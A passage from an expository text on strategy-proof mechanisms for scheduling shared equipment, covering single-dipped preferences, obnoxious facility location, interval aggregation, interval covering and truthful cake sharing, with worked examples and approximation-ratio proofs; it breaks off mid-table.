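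If the rule must also treat users alike, it can only be a vote with a quota, such as "stop at 18:00 if at least two users prefer it". *Anonymity and strategy-proofness on a domain of single-peaked and single-dipped preferences* (2024) credits this result for two alternatives to a 1983 work by Moulin. Each user's vote counts equally, however much that user has at stake. If the machine stops at 18:00 instead of 8:00, a user busy at 12:30 gains one hour, while a user busy at 8:00 gains ten.

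Some people, such as a technician who has to carry out the stop, may want it close to a particular time. If the manager knows who they are, a truthful rule can have more than two possible stopping times. *Strategy-proofness with single-peaked and single-dipped preferences* shows that every such rule has two steps. The first uses these people's ideal times to narrow the choice to at most two moments, and the second chooses between them.

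### Rules that may choose both ends

A rule that can return a set of moments has a little more freedom. In *Strategy-Proof Set-Valued Choice on Single-Dipped Domains* (September 2026), Basu Mallik, Bhattacharya and Khare require every moment in the set to be some user's favourite, so the set must be 8:00 alone, 18:00 alone, or both. Under their way of comparing sets, each user ranks the pair below her favourite end and above the other.

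They prove that every truthful rule of this kind holds a separate vote on whether to include each end. If it treats users alike, it has two thresholds, q₁ ≤ q₂:

- If fewer than q₁ users prefer 18:00, it chooses 8:00 alone.
- If at least q₁ but fewer than q₂ prefer 18:00, it chooses both.
- If at least q₂ prefer 18:00, it chooses 18:00 alone.

For example, with three users and thresholds of 1 and 3, the rule chooses a single moment only if everyone agrees. No group can lie so that one member gains and none loses.

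The assumed ranking makes sense if the set is a shortlist from which somebody later picks one moment, but not if both stops actually happen, because a user would rather have either stop alone than both.

Basu Mallik and colleagues also study rules that choose a block of fixed length. If users compare blocks by their best moments first, a truthful rule that respects unanimity can choose only the first or last block of the day. If the rule also treats users alike, the choice between those two blocks depends on a single threshold. The result may change if a user counts as preferring one block to another only when it is better under every admissible way of comparing sets. Some blocks then become incomparable, and in one example from the paper a middle block is not ruled out. But the example covers only one combination of preferences and is not a complete rule.

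### The majority mechanism

The usual mechanism for an obnoxious facility is a simple majority vote between the two ends. Cheng and Zhou (2015), in *A Survey on Approximation Mechanism Design without Money for Facility Games*, attribute it to Cheng, Yu and Zhang. On [0,1], if n₁ agents are in [0, 1/2] and n₂ are in (1/2, 1], the mechanism puts the facility at 0 when n₁ ≤ n₂ and at 1 otherwise, so the facility goes at the end further from the half with more agents.

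For Ada, Ben and Cleo, with busy moments at 9:00, 14:00 and 15:00, the distances in hours are:

| Stop | Ada | Ben | Cleo | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8:00 | 1 | 6 | 7 | 14 |
| 13:00 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| 18:00 | 9 | 4 | 3 | 16 |

Two of the three users are busy in the second half of the day, so the mechanism stops the machine at 8:00. The total distance is 14 hours, while the highest possible total is 16. The highest total always occurs at the start or end of the day, because each user's distance is a V-shaped function of the closing time, and a sum of V-shaped functions is highest at an end.

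A manager who always chose the end with the highest total would give Ben a reason to lie. If he reported 16:00 instead of 14:00, the totals would appear to be 16 hours at 8:00 and 14 hours at 18:00, so the stop would move to 8:00, six hours from his busy moment instead of four. Under the majority mechanism, a user can change only which end her vote counts for, so she does best to vote for the end she prefers.

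### Why the ratio is 3

Distance is now a benefit, so the approximation ratio is the highest possible total divided by the mechanism's total. Chan, Lin and Wang (2025), in *Obnoxious Facility Location Problems*, find the majority mechanism's ratio by pairing agents. If the mechanism chooses 0, at least as many agents are in the right half as in the left, so each agent on the left can be paired with a different one on the right.

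- The right-hand member of each pair is more than 1/2 from the facility, so the pair's total is more than 1/2.
- No location gives the pair more than 3/2. At either end, one member is at most 1 away and the other at most 1/2. Between the two members, their distances add up to at most 1.
- Any unpaired agent is on the right, so 0 is already the best location for her.

The highest possible total is therefore at most three times the mechanism's total. The ratio comes arbitrarily close to 3 if Ada is busy at 8:00 and Ben just after 13:00. The vote is then tied, so the machine stops at 8:00, for a total of about 5 hours, while stopping at 18:00 would give about 15.

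No deterministic truthful mechanism has a lower ratio. Feigenbaum and Sethuraman consider a rule whose two possible moments are a and b, with a < b. Suppose half the users are busy at a and half at b, and the rule chooses b. If the busy moments at a move to just before the midpoint of a and b, those users still prefer b, so a truthful rule must still choose it. The stop is then about (b − a)/2 from each of them and zero from the others. If the stop were at a, the first group would be about as far from it as before and the others would be b − a away, so the total distance would be about three times as high. A rule with only one possible moment does even worse, because everyone might be busy then.

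### What a lottery can achieve

If the manager tosses a fair coin between 8:00 and 18:00, each user's expected distance is half the day, so the ratio is at most 2. A better lottery, also due to Cheng, Yu and Zhang, chooses 0 with probability

P₀ = (n₂² + 2n₁n₂) / (n₁² + n₂² + 4n₁n₂)

and 1 otherwise. For the three users, n₁ = 1 and n₂ = 2, so the machine stops at 8:00 with probability 8/13. The expected total is (8 · 14 + 5 · 16)/13, or about 14.8 hours.

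This lottery has a ratio of 3/2. Suppose 0 is the better end. The total distance there is at most n₁/2 + n₂. Each user's distances to the two ends add up to 1, so the total at the wrong end is at least n₁/2. Choosing the wrong end therefore loses at most a fraction 2n₂/(n₁ + 2n₂) of the best total. The lottery does this with probability n₁(n₁ + 2n₂)/(n₁² + n₂² + 4n₁n₂), so its expected loss is at most

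2n₁n₂ / (n₁² + n₂² + 4n₁n₂).

This is at most 1/3, because n₁² + n₂² is at least 2n₁n₂, so the lottery achieves at least 2/3 of the best total. The same argument works if 1 is the better end.

The chance of stopping at 8:00 falls as more users report busy moments in the first half of the day, so a user who is busy early and wants the stop at 18:00 cannot gain by claiming to be busy late. The manager can draw the random number before collecting the reports, which turns the lottery into an ordinary vote with a quota. The lottery is therefore universally truthful.

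Nobody has shown that 3/2 is the best possible ratio for a lottery. Chan, Lin and Wang describe it as tight when they review earlier work, but Feigenbaum and Sethuraman prove only that no truthful lottery has a ratio below 2/√3, or about 1.155. A slightly weaker bound in Chan, Lin and Wang's paper has a simpler proof:

1. Put Ada at 1/3 and Ben at 2/3. Their distances from any point add up to at most 1, so one of them, say Ben, has an expected distance of at most 1/2.
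2. Now move Ben to 1. The expected distance between the facility and 2/3 must still be at most 1/2, because otherwise Ben would gain by reporting 1 when he is really at 2/3.
3. Under this limit, the best lottery chooses 0 with probability 3/4 and 2/3 with probability 1/4. Its expected total is 7/6, while the optimum, at 0, is 4/3. The ratio is 8/7, or about 1.143.

| Objective | Best deterministic ratio | Ratio of the best known lottery | No truthful lottery is below |
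|---|---|---|---|
| Total distance | 3 | 3/2 | 1.155 |
| Smallest distance | no finite ratio | grows with √n | 3/2 |

The second objective is for a manager who cares about the user whose busy moment is closest to the stop. A deterministic truthful rule can give no guarantee for this objective, because it can only choose between two moments, and a user may be busy at each. The stop then coincides with somebody's busy moment, even if another time would have suited everyone. Drawing a moment uniformly from the whole day sometimes avoids all the busy moments, but the guarantee weakens as the number of users n grows.

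### Circles and mixed wishes

The ratio of 3 for total distance also holds in some other settings. If the microscope runs day and night, its possible stopping times form a circle. When users want a daily event close to their preferred times, the circle can force the manager to let one user dictate the time. When they want it far away, Cheng and Zhou report a group strategyproof mechanism with a ratio of 3.

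Feigenbaum and Sethuraman also consider a manager who does not know which users want the stop nearby and which want it far away. She asks each user for a time and a type, and counts a vote for the end of the day that user would prefer. If the benefit to a user who wants the stop nearby is the length of the day minus the distance, the ratio is again 3. A lottery reduces the ratio to 23/13, about 1.77, by choosing the end with more votes with probability 12/23, the other end with probability 8/23 and the middle of the day with probability 3/23.

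## Choosing one block of open or closed hours

A manager who sets opening hours has to choose two points, a start and an end. Suppose the microscope can run at any time between 8:00 and 20:00, and all the users have to be present while it is open. Ada would like it to open from 8:00 to 14:00, Ben from 9:00 to 18:00 and Cleo from 12:00 to 20:00. The manager can choose the median start, 9:00, and the median end, 18:00.

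Yu (2026), in *Strategy-proof interval aggregation*, studies such rules for users with single-peaked preferences over blocks. Each user has one ideal block. She prefers one block to another if its start lies between her ideal start and the other block's start, and its end lies between her ideal end and the other block's end. Cleo, for example, prefers 10:00–19:00 to 9:00–18:00. The assumption does not determine how she ranks 12:00–18:00 against 9:00–20:00, because she may care more about the start or the end.

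Under this assumption, taking the two medians is truthful. As with a single point, a user who lies can only move each median further from her own ideal. The median start also never comes after the median end, because at least two of the three users want to end at or before the median end, and so want to start by then too.

A separate vote on each hour might not produce a single block. Miller (2026), in *The Limits of Tolerance*, gives an example that fits three users who want the machine open 10:00–15:00, 11:00–12:00 and 13:00–14:00, respectively. A majority wants it open from 11:00 to 12:00 and from 13:00 to 14:00, but not in between. The median start and end times give a single block, 11:00–14:00.

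### Why the two ends are separate

Miller proves that a truthful rule cannot use anyone's preferred end when it chooses the start. Suppose Ada's ideal start is 8:00, and the start of the chosen block moves when she changes only her reported end, from 14:00 to 16:00. The start she gets by being honest must be between 8:00 and the start she could get by lying, or she would lie if she cared enough about the start. Either report could be the honest one, so each of the two starts must be between 8:00 and the other. This is possible only if they are equal, so the start cannot have moved.

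Each end therefore follows Moulin's rules for a single point. Yu and Miller both show that every anonymous truthful rule adds n + 1 fixed "phantom" blocks to the n reports, then takes the median start and the median end. A manager can use the phantoms to guarantee core hours. If she adds 8:00–15:00 twice and 11:00–20:00 twice, the three users still get 9:00–18:00, and the machine would open by 11:00 and stay open until at least 15:00 whatever they reported.

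### Odd and even numbers of users

With an odd number of users, the two medians are also efficient (Pareto optimal). Suppose the medians give 9:00–18:00 and someone proposes opening and closing earlier. Fewer than half of the users want an earlier start, and fewer than half want an earlier end, so at least one user wants neither. That user would be worse off, because the current block lies between their ideal and the proposal. The same argument works for every other change to the block. Yu proves that no other anonymous and truthful rule is efficient.

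With an even number of users, no rule has all three properties. Suppose the two users are Ada, who wants 8:00–20:00, and Ben, who wants 13:00–15:00.

- *The earlier start and the earlier end* give 8:00–15:00. Both users may prefer 13:00–20:00, if Ada cares most about staying late and Ben about not starting early.
- *The later start and the later end* give 13:00–20:00. If their priorities are the other way round, both prefer 8:00–15:00.
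- *The earlier start and the later end* give 8:00–20:00, which is Ada's ideal. But if Ada wants only 8:00–9:00 and Ben only 19:00–20:00, the machine still opens all day, and both may prefer 13:00–15:00.

The later start and the earlier end do not always form a block. Asking the users how much they care about each end does not help, because Yu's result also covers rules that use full preferences. A manager with four users can keep truthfulness and efficiency if she gives up anonymity by counting one user's report twice. She then has five reports, and the argument for odd numbers applies.

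### Trading one end for the other

Even with three users, two can manipulate the medians together. Suppose Ada cares mainly about the start and Cleo mainly about the end. If both report 8:00–20:00, the median start moves from 9:00 to 8:00 and the median end from 18:00 to 20:00. Ada gets the start she wants and Cleo gets the end she wants, so both may be better off. Ben is worse off with both the new start and the new end.

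Yu proves that only two kinds of rule prevent such trades. One kind fixes the start or the end in advance, so the users choose a single point. The other responds to only one user's report. For two or more users, no rule is efficient, anonymous and group strategyproof. The median rule for a single closing time has all three properties when the number of users is odd, so the second free end makes the trades possible.

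### A block of fixed length

Often the manager already knows how long the block will be, for example because a technician comes for two hours, and has to choose only when it starts. In *Strategyproof Mechanisms for Activity Scheduling*, Xu, Li and Duan (2020) assume that each user wants the block to include one moment, which only she knows. Her cost is zero if the block includes it, and otherwise the distance from that moment to the nearer end of the block. Their example is a conference registration session, where an attendee who has an appointment in the same building wants to register around that time and avoid waiting.

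Suppose the technician's visit lasts two hours, and Ada, Ben and Cleo want it to include 9:00, 13:00 and 17:00 respectively. Ben is satisfied if the visit starts at any time from 11:00 to 13:00. Otherwise, his cost is the distance from the start to this range. This is the same problem as choosing a closing time when users accept a range of times, so the endpoint-median rule solves it. The ends of the three ranges are 7:00, 9:00, 11:00, 13:00, 15:00 and 17:00. If the manager chooses the earlier of the two middle ones, the visit starts at 11:00, and the users' costs are two, zero and four hours. Xu and colleagues prove that this choice minimises the social cost and is group strategyproof. For max cost, the best ratio of a deterministic truthful rule is 2, as it is for a single point.

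### Covering whole sessions

A user may need the machine for a whole session instead of a moment. Deligkas, Filos-Ratsikas and Voudouris (2023), in *Truthful Interval Covering*, assume that every user needs a session of the same known length as the public block, and that a user's cost is the part of the session that the block leaves uncovered. One of their examples is a town with a power generator that can run for a limited time, where residents want electricity at different hours. If the common length is 1, user i's session starts at sᵢ and the block starts at y, the cost is

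min{1, |sᵢ − y|}.

Once the block misses a user's session completely, moving it further away makes that user no worse off. A user whose session is five hours from the block is no worse off than one whose session is just outside it.

Every rule that takes the k-th smallest start is still truthful, but the median no longer minimises the social cost. Suppose the block and all sessions last two hours. Ada needs 8:00–10:00, Ben 11:00–13:00, and Cleo and Dan both need 17:00–19:00. The manager takes the earlier of the two middle starts, so the block covers Ben's session and leaves six hours uncovered. Covering Cleo's and Dan's sessions instead would leave only four hours uncovered. The two choices would be equally good if costs were distances between starts.

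The ratio in this example is 6/4 = 1.5. Deligkas and colleagues prove that for an even number of users n, the median has a ratio of 2 − 2/n, and no deterministic truthful rule does better. They state the result for every n, but their proof assumes n is even. For odd n, a formula that Voudouris published in 2026 implies that the median has a lower ratio of 2 − 4/(n + 1).

The proof that no rule does better is short for four users:

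1. Ada and Ben both need 8:00–10:00, and Cleo and Dan both need 17:00–19:00. Suppose the rule chooses 8:00–10:00.
2. Now let Ben need 9:59–11:59 instead. If he reported 8:00–10:00, he would get one minute of his session. A truthful rule must therefore give him at least that minute, so the block cannot move to Cleo and Dan.
3. Ada's and Ben's sessions now overlap by only a minute, so a two-hour block can cover at most two hours and one minute of their four hours. Almost six hours remain uncovered, although four would be possible.

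For larger groups, the proof repeats the second step, moving one user at a time, until the sessions on that side form a row.

The ratio is worse if the manager measures covered time instead. In the first example, the median covers two hours when four are possible. Deligkas and colleagues show that the median may cover only 2/n of the maximum, and that deterministic truthful rules can do essentially no better.

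### The best lottery over ranks

A manager can lower the ratio by drawing a rank at random before she sees the reports and using the start with that rank. Such a lottery is universally truthful. Deligkas and colleagues choose the start one third of the way through the ordered list, the median, or the start two thirds of the way through, each with probability 1/3, and prove that the ratio is at most 5/3.

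In August 2026, Voudouris, in *Optimal Rank Lotteries for Truthful Unit-Interval Covering*, found the exact ratio of every lottery of this kind. Let B be a run of consecutive ranks that does not include everyone, |B| the number of ranks in it, and p(B) the probability that the lottery draws one of them. The ratio is the largest value, over all such runs, of

1 + (|B| − 1)/(n − |B|) · (1 − p(B)).

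Each run represents an input in which the users in B all need the same session and nobody else's session overlaps with any other. The best block covers the shared session and leaves out n − |B| users. The lottery chooses this block with probability p(B). Otherwise, it chooses a block that covers one isolated session and leaves out n − 1 users.

To prove that no other input is worse, Voudouris rounds the starts to a random grid. The grid divides the day into cells as long as one session, here two hours, and is shifted by a random amount. Two starts half an hour apart then fall into different cells with probability 1/4, which is also the fraction of a session that one user loses if the block exactly covers the other's session. Voudouris then moves all starts in the same cell to a single point and keeps the points for different cells at least one session apart. On average, this doesn't change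 how much users lose under the lottery or under the best block, so for some position of the grid, the lottery does at least as badly relative to the best block as before. The users in the same cell as the best start now all need the same session. Spreading out everyone else's starts cannot reduce the loss under the lottery, and the result is one of the inputs in the formula.

For n ≥ 4, the lowest possible ratio is 3/2 − 1/(2⌊n/2⌋), where ⌊n/2⌋ is n/2 rounded down. If n is a multiple of four, the manager achieves this ratio by drawing uniformly from the middle half of the ranks. In the example with four users, she draws Ben's start or the next one with equal probability. This leaves five hours uncovered on average, which is 1.25 times the optimum.

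| Users | Median | Three-rank lottery | Best lottery over ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.50 | – | 1.25 |
| 5 | 1.33 | – | 1.25 |
| 6 | 1.67 | 1.50 | 1.33 |
| 12 | 1.83 | 1.58 | 1.42 |
| Limit for large groups | 2 | 1.67 | 1.50 |

Every rank is optimal with two users, and the median rank is optimal with three. The limit for larger groups arises because any lottery draws from one half of the ranks with probability at least 1/2, and the users in that half may have isolated sessions while the others all need the same one. The lottery then misses the shared session at least half of the time.

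### Beyond ranks

A universally truthful lottery might do better with rules that do not simply pick a rank. Voudouris proves that for four users, even such a lottery has a ratio of at least 9/8. The proof compares three situations with two-hour sessions:

| Situation | Ada's start | Ben's start | Cleo's start | Dan's start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada later | 9:00 | 9:00 | 11:00 | 12:00 |
| Middle | 8:00 | 9:00 | 11:00 | 12:00 |
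| Cleo later | 8:00 | 9:00 | 12:00 | 12:00 |

In the first and last situations, the best block leaves four hours uncovered. Consider what a deterministic truthful rule does in the middle one.

- *The block starts at 9:00 or earlier.* It misses Cleo's session completely. If she could get any of it by reporting 12:00, she would lie, so in the last situation the block must not overlap 11:00–13:00. At least five hours then remain uncovered.
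- *The block starts at 10:00 or later.* It misses Ada's session completely. If she could get any of it by reporting 9:00, she would lie, so in the first situation at least five hours remain uncovered.
- *The block starts between 9:00 and 10:00.* The rule then loses some time in both situations, and the extra losses add up to at least an hour.

Each rule therefore leaves a total of at least nine hours uncovered across the first and last situations, where the minimum possible is eight. A lottery over such rules also leaves at least nine uncovered on average, so its ratio is at least 9/8 in at least one of the two situations. For four users, the best ratio is between 9/8 and 5/4, but its exact value is unknown. It is also unknown whether lotteries that are truthful only in expectation can do better.

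For max cost, lotteries over ranks do not improve on a fixed rank. Suppose half of the users need 8:00–10:00 and half need 10:00–12:00. Any lottery over ranks covers one group completely and leaves the other with two uncovered hours, while a block from 9:00 to 11:00 would leave everyone with one. The ratio is 2, and Deligkas and colleagues show that every fixed rank achieves this.

### Private lengths

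These guarantees no longer hold if users can also lie about how long their sessions are. Suppose the manager has a two-hour block, Ada reports 8:00–10:00 and Ben reports 14:00–14:12. If the block covers less than a minute of Ada's session, then either all 120 of her minutes remain uncovered, or more than 119 of hers and all 12 of Ben's do. The best block leaves only Ben's 12 minutes uncovered, so the ratio is at least 10 in both cases.

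Suppose instead that the block covers at least a minute of Ada's session. Because the block is as long as her session, it must include the first or last minute of it, say the first. Suppose Ada really needs only that minute. She could get it by reporting 8:00–10:00, so a truthful rule must also give it to her when she reports honestly. Ben then loses 12 minutes, but the manager could have left only one minute uncovered, so the ratio is 12.

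The same argument, applied to shorter needs, rules out any fixed ratio. Deligkas and colleagues extend it to lotteries that are truthful in expectation, and to max cost. The difficulty arises because a user with a short need loses nothing by claiming a long one. In Chen and colleagues' cake-cutting mechanism, by contrast, a user who claims useless hours may receive them in place of useful ones.

If lengths differ but the manager knows them, she can always cover the start of the longest session. This rule is truthful because nobody can change whose session is longest. Its ratio is at most n for social cost and at most 2 for max cost.

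### A closure that cuts into sessions

Now suppose the block is a closure, and each user loses the part of her session that it overlaps. On an endless line, the manager can put the closure after everyone's session. Nobody loses any time, so nobody has a reason to lie.

A bounded day can be just as easy if it is long enough. Suppose the microscope runs for ten hours, the closure lasts one hour and three users each need a one-hour session. A session conflicts only with closures that start less than an hour before or after it, so each session rules out at most two hours of possible start times. The three sessions rule out at most six of the nine hours in which the closure could start, so the manager can choose the earliest closure that affects nobody. With n users and a closure as long as a session, this works if the day is at least 2n + 1 times as long as a session.

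When the day is crowded, users may have reason to lie. Suppose that on Saturdays the microscope is available only from 8:00 to 12:00 and must close for one two-hour block in that time. Ada needs 8:30–10:30 and Ben needs 9:15–11:15. They would lose a total of 2 hours 15 minutes if it closed from 8:00 to 10:00, and 1 hour 45 minutes if it closed from 10:00 to 12:00. A manager who minimises the total loss chooses the later closure, and Ben loses 75 minutes. If he claims to need 10:00–12:00, the earlier closure appears better, so she chooses it and he loses only 45 minutes.

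In this four-hour day, the closure and a user's session start at most two hours apart, so the user's loss is two hours minus the distance between the two starts. Preferences over the closure's start are therefore single-dipped, and Feigenbaum and Sethuraman's theorem limits a deterministic truthful rule to at most two possible closures. These must be the first and last two hours. If the rule could never close one end of the morning, users who all needed the other end would lose time when that loss was avoidable.

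A majority vote between these two closures limits the total loss to three times the optimum, and no deterministic truthful rule does better. The worst case has the same form as for a single moment. Half of the users need 8:59–10:59, half need 10:00–12:00, and the rule closes the machine from 10:00 to 12:00. Each pair of users, one from each half, then loses about three hours in total, while they would lose about one if the machine closed from 8:00 to 10:00.

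The problem is harder to settle when the day is less crowded than this but has no guaranteed free slot, because some closures affect a user and others do not. Deligkas and colleagues suggested future work on blocks that users want to avoid, and Xu and colleagues also planned to study overlaps.

### Keeping a closure away from busy moments

Xu and colleagues do have results for a closure of fixed length when each user has a single busy moment and wants the closure as far from it as possible. If the closure takes up less than half of the day, the manager can again hold a majority vote between the start and the end of the day. With d as the fraction of the day that the closure takes up, the ratio for total distance is (3 − 4d)/(1 − 2d). A lottery between the same two closures lowers it to (3 − 4d)/(2 − 3d). For a ten-hour day, the ratios are:

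| Length of the closure | Majority vote | Lottery |
|---|---|---|
| An instant | 3 | 1.50 |
| 1 hour | 3.25 | 1.53 |
| 2 hours | 3.67 | 1.57 |
| 4 hours | 7 | 1.75 |
| 5 hours or more | no finite ratio | 2 |

For example, suppose the day runs from 8:00 to 18:00, the closure lasts four hours, Ada is busy at 8:00, and Ben is busy just after 13:00. The vote is tied, so the manager closes the machine from 8:00 to 12:00. This closure includes Ada's busy moment and is about one hour from Ben's. A closure from 14:00 to 18:00 would be six hours from Ada's busy moment and about one hour from Ben's, for a total of about seven hours.

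With a six-hour closure, the two options are 8:00–14:00 and 12:00–18:00. Suppose Ada is busy at 11:59 and Ben at 14:01, and the rule chooses 8:00–14:00. If Ada were busy at 8:00 instead, a truthful rule would have to keep the earlier closure. Otherwise, she could gain by reporting 8:00 when she is really busy at 11:59. The total distance between the closure and their busy moments would stay at one minute, although the later closure would be four hours from Ada's busy moment. Xu and colleagues prove that this can happen with any deterministic truthful rule that chooses between two closures. They expect that adding more options would not help, but have not proved it. For closures that take up at least a third of the day, they show only that no deterministic truthful rule has a ratio below 2 and no truthful lottery has one below 4/3.

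The problem becomes easy again if distance does not matter and a closure either hits a user's busy moment or misses it. The manager can then choose the closure that hits the fewest users and break ties by taking the latest. Suppose this closure hits Ben. Lying cannot raise the number of users it appears to hit, and cannot lower the number for any closure that misses him, so he cannot make the manager switch to a closure he prefers. The same argument shows that the rule is truthful for sessions of any length, as long as even a short interruption ruins the whole session. Xu and colleagues prove that the rule is also group strategyproof. In the Saturday example, Ben had a reason to lie only because he would have lost more time under one closure than the other.

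### Planning road closures with payments

A manager who can charge for the effects of a closure does not have to give up the best plan. *Planning under Uncertainty for Coordinating Infrastructural Maintenance* (Scharpff, Spaan and colleagues, 2013) applies this idea to roads, and illustrates the value of careful planning with the A40 motorway in Essen, Germany. In the summer of 2012, the authorities closed a section for three months instead of keeping it open with fewer lanes for two years. They diverted traffic to parallel motorways, where conditions hardly worsened. The closure avoided an estimated €3.5 million in costs from traffic jams and lowered the cost of construction.

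In Scharpff and colleagues' model, the agents are the contractors who maintain the roads, not the drivers. Each contractor privately knows how much a job would cost at different times. The road authority knows how much traffic delay each combination of jobs would cause. It chooses the plan with the best total result and charges each contractor for the loss it causes the others.

Suppose two contractors each have to close one of two parallel roads for a month, in June or July, and traffic can cope only if they choose different months. Their costs are:

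| Road | June | July |
|---|---|---|
| Northern | €20,000 | €50,000 |
| Southern | €10,000 | €60,000 |

The cheapest plan closes the southern road in June and the northern road in July. The southern contractor pays €30,000, because without the southern job the northern contractor could have worked in June, and the northern contractor pays nothing. If the northern contractor falsely claims that working in July would cost €200,000, the authority swaps the two months. The northern contractor then saves €30,000 in costs but pays a €50,000 charge for moving the southern job to July.

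Real jobs may fail or take longer than planned, so the mechanism uses a policy that specifies what each contractor should do in every possible situation. It also recalculates the charges in every period. Honesty is then each contractor's best strategy in every period, as long as the others are honest.

The charges guarantee honest reporting only if the policy is exactly optimal. An approximation may give the contractors a reason to lie, so the authority has to solve a difficult planning problem exactly. In facility location without payments, by contrast, the manager accepts an approximation to make the users honest. In tests on generated problems with jobs that might fail, Scharpff and colleagues' best method found optimal policies for five contractors with three possible jobs each within a three-hour limit. In smaller tests with two contractors, total costs were much higher when each planned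 alone. The costs were closer to the optimum when the contractors took turns adjusting their plans to each other's, but this procedure does not guarantee honest cost reports.

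## Choosing any set of open hours up to a limit

A single block of open hours cannot serve users who need the microscope at opposite ends of the day. Suppose the day again runs from 8:00 to 18:00, but the laboratory can pay a technician for only five hours. The manager may choose any open hours, in one block or several, as long as they total no more than five. All the users share the microscope while it is open.

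In *Truthful Cake Sharing*, Xiaohui Bei, Xinhang Lu and Warut Suksompong call this problem *cake sharing*. The limit α is 1/2 here. Valuations are piecewise uniform, and a user's utility is the length of time that she both wants and can use, regardless of how many others use it. *Voting in Divisible Settings* (Suksompong and Teh, 2026) surveys this model and two related ones, one in which voters divide a budget and one in which they choose a mixture of outcomes.

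The mechanism may also *block* a user, that is, keep her out of open hours that she did not ask for. Most of the positive results depend on its ability to do this.

### Raising the lowest total first

The *leximin* rule maximises the lowest utility any user gets. Among the schedules that achieve this, it maximises the second-lowest utility, then the third-lowest, and so on. Each user may then use only the open hours on her list.

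Suppose Ada wants [0, 1/2], which is 8:00 to 13:00, and Ben wants [1/4, 7/8], which is 10:30 to 16:45. Both want 10:30 to 13:00, so the manager opens for that whole period. She splits the remaining two and a half hours equally between time that only Ada wants and time that only Ben wants. One possible schedule is 9:15 to 14:15, or [1/8, 5/8]. Ada can use it until 13:00 and Ben from 10:30, so each gets 3 hours 45 minutes, or 3/8 of the day.

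For larger groups, the manager can find the schedule with linear programs. She cuts the day at every start and end time on the lists, and xⱼ is the amount of time she opens in the j-th interval. For Ada and Ben, the first program is to maximise t subject to

- x₁ + x₂ ≥ t (Ada's time),
- x₂ + x₃ ≥ t (Ben's time),
- x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ ≤ 5,

where each xⱼ lies between zero and the length of its interval. The solution is t = 3.75.

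This program finds only the lowest utility. Suppose instead that Ada wants 8:00 to 9:00, Ben 9:00 to 13:00 and Cleo 13:00 to 18:00. The first program gives t = 1, because Ada wants only one hour. For each user, another program then checks whether that user can get more than t while everyone else keeps at least t. Ada cannot get more, so the manager fixes her utility at one hour and maximises the lower of the other two utilities. Ben and Cleo get two hours each. The number of programs grows at most with the square of the number of users, so the running time is polynomial.

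Several schedules may be optimal, but each user gets the same amount of time in all of them. If two optimal schedules gave Ada different amounts, the manager could open each interval for the average of its open times in the two schedules, and the new schedule would rank above both under leximin.

### Why lying does not pay

A user can lie by claiming useless hours, by concealing useful ones, or both. Suppose Ben submits a false list, and let H be the time he really wants among the hours he can then use. Bei, Lu and Suksompong prove that H is no longer than what he gets by being honest. They first shorten his false list until only H is left:

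1. Remove the hours that he claimed but the manager did not open. The schedule is still optimal, because it gives everyone as much as before and no other schedule has become better.
2. Ben now gets everything on his list. Remove the hours that he does not really want. A user who gets everything she asks for still does so if she asks for less, so Ben gets all of H.

Ben could therefore get H by listing only H, which is part of his honest list. It remains to show that a user cannot get more time by asking for only some of the hours she wants.

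Suppose Ben could get more time by reporting a shorter list. Leximin gives him less time with his full list only because this helps someone who would otherwise have less than he does. The time that any given schedule gives that person does not depend on Ben's list. With the shorter list, the manager could therefore still improve the outcome by moving slightly towards the schedule for the full list. The worse-off person would gain and Ben would still have more time than that person, so the schedule for the shorter list was not optimal.

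For this result, the manager has to compare the hours each user gets, not the fraction of each user's wishes that she meets. Suppose the day runs from 8:00 to 17:00 and three hours can be open. Ada wants 8:00 to 11:00 and Ben wants 11:00 to 14:00, so each gets 90 minutes. If the manager equalised fractions, Ben could claim to want 11:00 to 17:00, and she would have to give him two hours and Ada one. Ben's two hours might all fall before 14:00, in which case he would gain 30 minutes by lying.

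### How much each user is sure to get

A truthful rule can still be very unfair. If the manager always opens 8:00 to 13:00, nobody can gain by lying, but a user who wants only the afternoon gets nothing. Bei, Lu and Suksompong therefore ask what fraction of her wanted time a user is sure to get. Under leximin with n users, it is

α / (n − (n − 1)α).

For two users and α = 1/2, this is (1/2)/(3/2), or one third. For three users, it is one quarter.

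The manager could always reserve an equal part of the open time for each user. With two users and five open hours, leximin therefore gives each of them at least two and a half hours, or everything they want if that is less. There are two cases:

- A user who wants at most 7.5 hours gets at least 2.5/7.5 = 1/3 of them, or all of them.
- A user who wants 7.5 + x hours has no use for the other 2.5 − x. Even if all of those are open, she can use 2.5 + x of the five open hours, and (2.5 + x)/(7.5 + x) is at least 1/3.

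The worst case occurs when Ada wants 8:00 to 10:30 and Ben wants the other 7.5 hours of the day. Each gets 2.5 hours, which is all of what Ada wants and a third of what Ben wants. Replacing 2.5 hours with α/n and 7.5 hours with 1 − (n − 1)α/n gives the general formula.

If users always reported honestly, the manager could guarantee one half by opening half of every interval between the times on the lists. No rule can guarantee more than α, because a user who wants the whole day can get at most α of it. But opening a fixed fraction of each interval gives users a reason to conceal breakpoints, as in cake cutting.

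Leximin has the best guarantee among truthful rules that are *position oblivious*, meaning that only the lengths of wanted time matter. Suppose a rule of this kind guaranteed 35% to each of two users when five hours can be open:

1. Ada and Ben each want 2.6 hours, with none in common. One of them, say Ada, gets at most 2.5.
2. Now Ada wants all of the 7.4 hours that Ben does not. The guarantee gives her at least 2.59 of them.
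3. Finally, Ada really wants only 2.6 hours, including the 2.59 from step 2. The lengths are the same as in step 1, so an honest report gets her at most 2.5. If she reports as in step 2, she gets 2.59.

The same argument rules out any guarantee above one third, but it does not cover rules that treat the morning and the afternoon differently. For position-oblivious rules, requiring truthfulness divides the best possible guarantee by n − (n − 1)α, which is 1.5 in this example. This factor is close to n if the manager can open for only a small part of the day and close to 1 if she can open for nearly all of it.

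### Multiplying the users' hours

The manager could instead maximise the product of the users' utilities. For two users, this gives the same result as leximin. Both rules first open time that both users want, then add equal amounts for each until they reach the limit or one user has all the time they want. In the latter case, the other user gets whatever can still be opened. The product rule is therefore also truthful for two users if the manager can block.

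With more users, the product rule gives more weight to larger groups. Suppose Ada wants the morning and 19 colleagues want the afternoon. Leximin opens two and a half hours of each, while the product rule opens 15 minutes of the morning and 4 hours 45 minutes of the afternoon.

The product rule is not truthful in general, even with blocking. Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin (2017), in *Fair mixing*, had shown this for a related model, and Bei, Lu and Suksompong found an example in which one user only has to leave something off her list. Six users share a machine for an eight-hour day, and the manager can open two hours:

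| User | Hours of the day that the user wants |
|---|---|
| Ada | 1, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 |
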